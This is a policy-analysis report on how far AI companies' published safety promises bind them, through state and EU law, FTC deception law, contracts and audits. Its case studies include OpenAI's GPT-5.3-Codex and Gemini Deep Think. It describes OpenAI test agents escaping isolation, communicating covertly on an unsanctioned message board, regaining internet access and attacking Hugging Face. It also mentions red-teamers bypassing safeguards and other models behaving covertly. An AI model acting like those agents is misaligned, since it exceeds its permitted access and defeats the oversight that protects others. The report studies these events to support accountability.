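New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and cut the penalties to their current levels.

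Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual audits from 2028. These could fill a gap in California's law, where the attorney general currently relies on whistleblowers (whom the law protects), the press, and the company's own reports to learn that a company has broken its own framework. An audit will help only if the auditor is free to report findings unfavorable to the company.

Congress could override all three state laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and the next one might succeed.

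The EU's AI Act puts the main duties in the law itself, so a company can't remove them by editing its framework. A company that provides one of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate it, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's legal duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, as it does under an ordinary safety framework, but the European Commission can disagree, ask for the evidence and evaluate the model. If a signatory concluded that a risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway, it would struggle to convince the Commission that it had met its legal duty to reduce the risk.

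Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies if it finds that they acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. This is closer to a power to block a release than anything in the American statutes, although the Commission would normally use it after release. How much the Act demands in practice will depend on how the Commission and the courts interpret words such as "systemic" and "acceptable".

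### What the maximum fines amount to

OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue projects a recent month or quarter over a whole year, so it overstates a fast-growing company's revenue for the year, but $20 billion is a convenient figure to compare with the maximum penalties. At that rate, the company takes in about $38,000 a minute.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it |
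|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | State attorney general | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | State attorney general | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

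One maximum fine in the EU equals 600 maximum penalties in California. The EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than keeping the promise. Suppose a new model would raise this company's revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, and finishing the promised safeguards would delay the release by a month, costing about $83 million in revenue. A single maximum penalty in California would be just over 1% of that, so the company would make more money by breaking its promise even if it was certain to be caught. The European maximum would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company thought it had more than about a 14% chance of paying it.

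This calculation leaves out other losses. A lawsuit can expose a company's internal emails in court, and a company found to have lied about safety could lose customers and staff. For a company that sells to banks and governments, those losses might easily exceed $1 million. Several violations would also raise the total. But a reader who sees that a promise is "legally enforceable" should still look up the penalty, because $1 million is a small part of what a major release is worth.

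### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It doesn't mention AI, but it can apply to safety promises that no AI law covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. It can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone.

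The test separates principles from commitments fairly well. "We care deeply about safety" is too vague to be false, but "We test every model before release" is false if the company has released an untested model. Promises are harder to judge, because a company that meant to keep one and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anybody. But if the company stops keeping a promise and leaves it on its website, it is misleading the people who read it.

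Materiality may be the hardest part to prove for frontier safety. People choosing a chatbot may care whether it keeps their conversations private, but it is less obvious that they would switch because of how the company isolates its unreleased models. However, the FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, on the reasonable theory that the company wouldn't make them otherwise. A business customer might also well ask how a company isolates its models before connecting one to its own systems.

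The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, for example, Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated that order. The payment was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, three times the EU's maximum percentage for fines on AI model providers.

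On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed an investigation that it had opened that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The confirmation came a day after the White House accord, and the Cato Institute had suggested that the FTC might enforce promises like those in the accord.

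Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios' report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the request includes marketing materials. An agency building a deception case would want both the safety records and the marketing materials, to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

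An inquiry does not always lead to a penalty. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. His membership doesn't mean he will be lenient with the companies, but it gives outsiders a reason to watch whether the inquiry leads to any action.

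### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which its agents acted without authorization. The allegations are unproven, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The state makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct harmful to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value.

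The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly challenges statements about how OpenAI tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental testing "under strict control and with constant oversight". The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

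If OpenAI promised constant oversight, that promise is a strong example of a checkable statement, because a company that watches constantly shouldn't need the victim to tell it about an attack lasting two and a half days. But "strict control" and "constant oversight" are the state's summary of what OpenAI told the public. A court would have to read OpenAI's own words, including any qualifications, and decide how a reasonable person would have understood them.

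NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It also reports the state's claim that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

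California can't say how serious the incidents were because, it alleges, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. In its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, which may be as useful to the public as any penalty.

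#### The part played by Senate Bill 53

Neither of the two claims is brought under Senate Bill 53, and the caption of the complaint doesn't cite it, although the legislature wrote it for frontier AI and gave the attorney general the sole right to enforce its penalties. The state could still rely on a breach of Senate Bill 53, because the word "unlawful" in the older Unfair Competition Law covers breaches of other statutes. Unlike Senate Bill 53, the Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a company to change how it works, and it doesn't require the state to connect the conduct to a catastrophe that could kill more than 50 people.

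The state wants injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and any profits that came from the alleged misconduct. NPR also mentions damages, although the title of the complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, penalties and other equitable relief. (Abatement means an order to remove a nuisance.)

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but how a court counts violations could matter far more than that amount. If a court counted 80 incidents against both the company and its nonprofit parent, the total would be $400,000, which the company in the table would earn in under 11 minutes. However, courts can count misleading statements by how many times a company made them or how many people they reached. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing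 of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At $2,500 for each of two defendants, OpenAI would reach the EU's $600 million after 120,000 violations.

The state's most important request is probably for an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it can't pay to ignore an injunction, because a court can keep increasing the punishment until the company obeys. If an injunction forbade certain tests until an outside expert had approved the test environment, that approval would be a binding requirement. The state would get such an injunction only if it won the case or OpenAI agreed to it in a settlement.

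#### OpenAI's answer and the other lawsuits

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with such behaviour. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard, he said the company had notified the organisations affected and commissioned a separate independent report.

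NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This could help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unfair or a nuisance, because a court may ask what a careful developer would have done, and other developers' failures suggest that these models are hard to contain. It helps less against the claim of deception, because if containment is hard for everyone, a company has more reason to avoid telling the public that it has the matter under strict control.

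Days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, drew up a complaint under the same Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask only for an injunction. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law. They also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for groups mainly concerned with a danger to everyone.

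Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its own deceptive-practices law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Materiality should be easier to establish in that case, because it plainly matters to users and their parents whether a chatbot might encourage self-harm.

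### When a contract adopts the promise

A contract can make a published promise legally binding without any new law. The California memorandum on OpenAI's restructuring is one example, and an FTC order that a company accepts in a settlement works similarly. An ordinary customer, such as a hospital buying access to a model, could also attach the developer's safety framework to its contract and require the developer to follow it.

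If the contract refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the developer can still weaken the promise by publishing a new version. If the hospital attaches a dated copy, the developer has to keep to that copy until the contract ends or the hospital agrees to a change. The contract should also include a remedy that the hospital would use, such as a right to cancel and get a refund. Without one, the hospital may have to prove how much the breach cost it, which is hard if the developer skipped a safety test and nothing went wrong.

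The main weakness of a contract is that normally only the parties can enforce it. If the developer offers the hospital a discount to overlook the breach, the hospital may accept, and the public has no say. A government customer is better placed to protect the public because it buys on a large scale and is supposed to care about people outside the deal.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

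The usual objection to holding companies liable for their safety promises is that they will make fewer of them. After the California case, a lawyer who reads "we monitor our agents constantly" will want to change it to "we use a range of monitoring tools". The public then learns less, and the company's engineers lose a clear standard to work to. If only companies that promise a lot face lawsuits, the law could reward those that promise nothing.

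There is some evidence for this. Critics say the compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for Senate Bill 53 omit some important commitments from the companies' voluntary frameworks. Privacy policies are another discouraging precedent. The FTC has treated false privacy promises as deception for decades, and many companies have long policies full of "may" that promise users very little.

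One reply is that a smaller promise is often better than a false bigger one. A customer who reads "constant oversight" may not ask which monitoring tools the company uses, as they would after reading "we use a range of monitoring tools." A company can also avoid liability under deception law by doing what it said it would. Senate Bill 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements that turn out to be wrong, but not a company's failure to follow its own framework.

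That reply works for factual claims such as "we monitor constantly", but less well for ambitious commitments about the future, because it would be a real loss if companies stopped making them. A company might sincerely intend to keep a model off the market until outsiders have tested it, but leave this out of its framework because a lawyer can't be sure that it will always be possible.

It is better to make some duties independent of what a company promises. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk applies regardless of what a company's framework says. Public nuisance law works the same way, so California can argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public without showing that the company broke a promise. In 2017, a California court used nuisance law to hold paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. Applying it to software tests would be a bigger step, and OpenAI will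 presumably argue that judges shouldn't decide how to test AI models.

Government has to define independent duties and may do it badly, but these duties reduce what a company gains by staying silent. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer can lower its legal risk by writing a weaker framework. Under the EU's law, the developer would still have the duty, and a weak framework would make it harder to show compliance.

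## Testing whether a promise changed permissions or practice

A court or regulator can punish a broken promise only after somebody has shown that the company broke it. The wording of the promise can't settle that. The answer depends on who could copy a file, which customers could use a model, and what the staff did when an alarm went off. An audit of practice takes five steps:

1. Restate the promise as something that an observer could see. "We protect our model weights" might become "nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval". If the wording allows two very different restatements, keep both and grade each.
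2. Fix the date on which the promise took effect, because earlier conduct can't break it.
3. Find out what the company was doing just before that date.
4. Collect evidence of what it did afterwards. A server log from an ordinary working day is better than an account that the company wrote for the audit.
5. Grade the result as kept, broken, untestable or no change.

Suppose a company promises that from 1 March only staff who need the model's weights for their work will be able to copy them. In February, 400 employees could copy them. If only 40 can in June, and all of them work on running the model, the company has *kept* the promise. If 400 still can, the company has probably *broken* it. If the company won't disclose the number, or never defined "need", the promise is *untestable*. If only 40 employees could copy the weights all along, the grade is *no change*, because the company kept its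 word without having to do anything differently.

The third step is easy to skip, but without it nobody can tell whether a company changed its conduct to keep a promise or was already doing what it promised. A company can easily earn credit by promising what it already does. Such a promise isn't evidence that promises change conduct. It may still be useful, since it could stop a manager from widening access next year, though an audit in June would not show that benefit.

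A grade also needs a note on the quality of the evidence. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores how well a public document supports a safety claim and separately labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low, because a company can write a careful document about tests that no outsider can inspect. Samadi's rubric covers only documents, but the same separation can be applied to grading conduct. "Kept, low confidence" is a respectable grade and may be the most common one for AI companies.

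### Which evidence counts for most

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who outside the company can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists and approval logs | Who was able to act, who approved it, and when | Almost nobody, unless an auditor, regulator or court obtains them |
| Release records | What the company released, on what date, to whom and with what limits | Anyone, for public products |
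| Budgets and staffing | Whether anybody has the time and money to do the promised work | Mainly investors. Others can see job advertisements and some departures |
| Incident reports | Which protections were working on the day something went wrong | Anyone, if the company publishes them. Regulators see some others |
| Staff testimony | What people did in practice, including unrecorded exceptions | Courts, legislators and journalists, when staff are willing or obliged to talk |
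| Company statements | What the company is prepared to claim | Anyone |

Access lists rank first as evidence because they record permissions directly, and because staff usually create them to run a system, without thinking about how they will look. Company statements rank last because they are easy to write. This order isn't rigid. Testimony under oath, such as Zico Kolter's that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay, may be worth more than an incident report that the company edited itself.

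Outsiders can always see company statements and release records, and they should use the release records as much as they can. A customer can check on launch day whether the company has withheld a feature as promised. To check internal conduct, outsiders usually need the company's cooperation. After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what an independent investigation of an AI incident should establish. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

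### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The largest test of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories of the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The eight commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers first turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of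 company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on only 75.6% of the combinations, even though both were careful, used the same rubric and could answer only yes or no. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to vague commitments and uneven documents. This suggests that writing a rubric isn't enough to make a vague promise testable.

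The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and only Anthropic indicated having an insider-risk programme. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the company scores if Google and Amazon earned one point each, which would give the sixteen companies 8 of the 48 available points.

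The study's main limit is that it scores what companies disclosed, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security for its model weights might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have little to protect. Most of the eleven zeros for weight security should therefore count as "untestable" in the terms of the audit above, rather than as evidence that companies left their weights unguarded.

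The same limit can make a company look better than it is, because the researchers could read a company's description of its access controls but not the access list. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The average score for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that produce neither got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that produce either, the average was 84%.

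The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show whether companies changed their practices to meet the commitments or were already doing what they promised. There are hints that some of the high scores reflect existing practice. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched how the first seven already did business. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. That would supply the missing baseline, but companies have an obvious reason to overstate the commitments' effect, so somebody should check their answers.

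### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks with little supervision. It was the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out.

In the framework, OpenAI attaches several requirements to that level, two of which make good tests of practice. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders the model, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment".

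#### Safeguards against misuse

The first requirement changed permissions. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that OpenAI was not immediately offering full access through its API, the interface that lets customers run a model automatically and at scale. OpenAI also restricted high-risk cybersecurity uses and set up a programme for vetted security professionals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, users who often rely on the riskier functions must verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below the threshold, which provides a rough baseline for comparison. The grade is "kept", with fairly high confidence, because customers could see some of the restrictions.

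The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a single method that got past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden requests, given repeated attempts. OpenAI's own testers found six methods that worked on every example they had to try. OpenAI disclosed these results and went ahead, arguing that it would still detect and act against people who used such methods. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the safeguards existed but can't show that they fell short of the rule.

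#### Safeguards against misalignment

The second requirement led to a public dispute. The clause has no condition about how autonomous the model is. But in the next column of the same table, which describes the danger, OpenAI writes that a model able to get around its safeguards could undermine the company's control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

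OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it wrote that it had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way that an adequate safety case for internal use would require. It added in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

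*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz came to the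 same conclusion.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. If a danger arises only when a model has two capabilities, requiring protection against a model that has one seems wasteful. But the framework already has a place for this argument. Its discussion of safeguards against misalignment lists five kinds of claim that could show the risk is under control, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence is a set of autonomy tests showing that the model can't act alone. Read this way, the requirement still applies to a model without autonomy, but OpenAI can meet it fairly easily if it has those tests.

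In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI took the model's results in simulated cyberattacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular, a security company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but not zero rates of covert behaviour. From this evidence, a reader could not say with confidence whether the model had long-range autonomy.

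The grade for the second requirement depends on how the clause is read. OpenAI broke the requirement if the clause is taken at its plain words and the company's internal use was large-scale. OpenAI's narrower reading makes the requirement untestable until somebody has a good test of autonomy. The plain words deserve more weight, because OpenAI published its reading on the day it released the first model that reading would exempt. Samadi also found the April 2025 version of the text still in place in June 2026, four months after OpenAI had promised a clearer one.

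No regulator had settled the dispute when Nolan wrote about it, five days after the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI includes no claim under Senate Bill 53.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February, a week after OpenAI's release, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The public account of the dispute that followed comes mainly from Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, questioned Google about the update.

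Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase. The comparison is a little unfair because Deep Think works longer on each problem than the standard model does, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline. A high score on reasoning puzzles also doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, but the duty, as quoted, depends on performance, and the purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether the danger has increased.

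When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had also run "additional safety evaluations", which showed the update was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that people spent that week using an unannounced frontier model while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

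The first answer is weak even if it's accurate, because the clause is about what an update achieves, and a company can greatly improve a system's performance without replacing the underlying model. The second answer, if accurate, would be enough, because the words Gallagher quotes require Google to evaluate the update and don't mention publishing the results. The Midas Project had asked about publication, which is a different promise.

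The grade is "untestable". The only evidence that Google ran the evaluations is a company statement made after a different answer had failed to satisfy the questioner. "Additional safety evaluations" could mean a full set of tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, or a quick check that the model still refuses rude requests. Gallagher's inference about the new model is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, since a company can release two products a week apart without one containing the other. A test report dated before 12 February that named the exact model would settle both questions. Google could probably publish the date, the model's name and the list of tests without helping an attacker.

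### Test agents before the Hugging Face attack

Promises about internal practice are the hardest to audit because there are no release records to check, but an accident can lead to the publication of other evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical report of more than 30 pages, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports too. Outsiders could then compare what OpenAI had written about monitoring and isolation with what was in place.

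OpenAI's earlier statements differ in strength. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "will require" certain security practices for models at the High level, including layered protection with "workload isolation" and staff on call day and night to detect incidents and respond to them "rapidly". The framework also lists protections against misaligned models, such as limits on internet access and a second AI that watches an agent's actions, but OpenAI calls these examples and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. In the February 2026 system card, the company said that it was accelerating its work on monitoring internal use.

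| What OpenAI had written | What was in place by July 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Security for High models includes "workload isolation" | Separate containers and network controls, which the agents got around | Kept if the promise was to have controls, broken if it was to isolate the agents |
| On-call staff detect incidents and respond "rapidly" | A same-day response on 5 July, but 11 days before anyone detected the activity that began on 8 July | Partly broken |
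| OpenAI is "accelerating" its work on internal monitoring | Tests that ran without the automatic review OpenAI uses in its products | Untestable, because OpenAI gave no date or level of coverage |

The first two grades assume that the High-level requirements applied to both models. That seems likely, since one was GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly capable".

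#### Isolation

OpenAI intended the agents in most of its tests to work alone. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Their containers were separate, but the agents could reach the same internal software service and leave messages there. OpenAI traces the first such board to May, when many agents shared a login to the service. It removed that login from new runs in early July, but the agents found a way to leave messages without a login. An access list would have shown the shared login before the first board appeared, which is a good reason to rank access lists first.

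Some agents also reached the internet from tests that were not supposed to allow it. In a letter that several states' attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the company "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was isolated. One way to confirm this, which OpenAI's own framework lists among its examples of good evidence, is to attack the protections deliberately and see whether they hold. The company may have done some of this before July, but if so, it missed the weaknesses that mattered. Even afterwards, OpenAI claimed in a heading of its technical report that it had run such tests "in a secure environment". This may only have meant that the designers intended the environment to be secure, but the heading would have misled anyone who read nothing else.

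#### Monitoring

The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without several of the protections that OpenAI's customers get, including its cyber safeguards and automatic review. OpenAI had a sound reason to switch some of them off, because the tests measure the most a model can do and a filter that blocks hacking would hide that. But switching off some protections makes the remaining ones more important. A monitor that watches a run and stops it when the agent leaves the test environment need not affect the measurement.

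OpenAI also argues that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable tool and wasn't using it on the tests where it had deliberately removed other protections. A careful reader might have suspected a gap as early as February. The system card says that monitoring covered "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". A scaffold is the software that lets a model take actions. That wording doesn't mention research models in training or tests with unusual setups.

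#### Response to warnings

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. Staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. The people who led the response to the server failure on 5 July did not realise how significant the message board was. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained access to the internet.

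OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and about eight weeks after the first warning. In the technical report, OpenAI says it connected the activity to the attack the next day and then told Hugging Face. By this account, OpenAI discovered its part in the attack without being told by Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

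An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had monitoring would have found that it did. Alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both, but no rule required them to stop the tests. When a company promises monitoring, an auditor should therefore pick a few past alerts and ask who saw each one, whom they told, and what stopped as a result.

#### How far to trust the reports

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how these events reflect on it, but it is more credible than an ordinary company statement because so much of it embarrasses the company. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably not have volunteered that its staff saw forbidden internet access in May.

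The outside investigation was real, but its scope was narrow. METR praised OpenAI for sharing broader sets of transcripts, including a more complete set in mid-August, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. However, Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but excludes the warnings in May and June and the final days, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The excluded weeks matter at least as much for judging whether OpenAI's staff followed its promises about monitoring and response. A future agreement could let outside investigators set the period.

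The incident also bears on the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had complained about missing safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, and OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring came too late to prevent harm. Five months later, stronger models inside the company did harm that OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch in time. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't take part in the attack, so the attack doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about that model's autonomy. But if OpenAI had read its clause strictly in February, it would have had to build better internal safeguards or limit its internal use of the model. Nobody can know whether those safeguards would have covered the July tests, which used a different setup.

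#### A new promise to audit

Since the attack, OpenAI has paused some of its work and made a much more precise promise. It says it has "universal monitoring" for risky actions and misalignment across all agentic uses of its Astra model, "including training and evaluation". The monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts the activity. Unlike the February statement, the new one covers the kinds of run that caused the trouble in July and includes a way to stop them.

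The new promise is still a company statement, and NPR reports that OpenAI and outside researchers have found further incidents of agents behaving in unintended ways since July. Those incidents don't necessarily break the promise, because some happened before it and monitoring a model doesn't guarantee that it behaves as intended. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could test the promise by comparing a list of every Astra run in a given week with a list of the runs that the monitors covered. If monitoring is "universal", the lists should match. The auditor could also stage a harmless escape during a training run, without warning the security team, and time how long someone takes to stop it.

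## Judging whether the document caused the decision

A company that does what it promised may have had other reasons for doing it. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, its safety framework may have forced the decision, but its managers may also have feared a lawsuit or thought the model too unreliable to sell. An outsider who always credits the framework will trust it too much when the company has no other reason to hold back. A company may also follow its policy only while it gives up little by doing so. Years of compliance are then poor evidence of what it will do when it has to give up a lot.

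Four tests help to separate the document's effect from everything else:

- **Did the company cite the clause at the time?** A reason given on the day is better evidence than one given a year later, and a named clause is better than "our commitment to safety".
- **Did the decision cost something?** If it cost nothing, the company had no motive to do otherwise.
- **Did it come before or after outside pressure?** If a scandal came first, the scandal may be the cause.
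- **Would the company have acted the same without the clause?** Nobody can observe this directly, but it is possible to look at what the company was already doing, and how it treated models just below the threshold.

The last test directly addresses the reader's main question, and the other three mostly provide evidence for answering it. Citation is the easiest to fake, because a company that acted out of fear looks better if it says it acted on principle.

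### What OpenAI's framework required of Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best recent case, because OpenAI had published a rule for this situation long before it had the model. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, was in force in August and September 2026. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the page that introduced that version.

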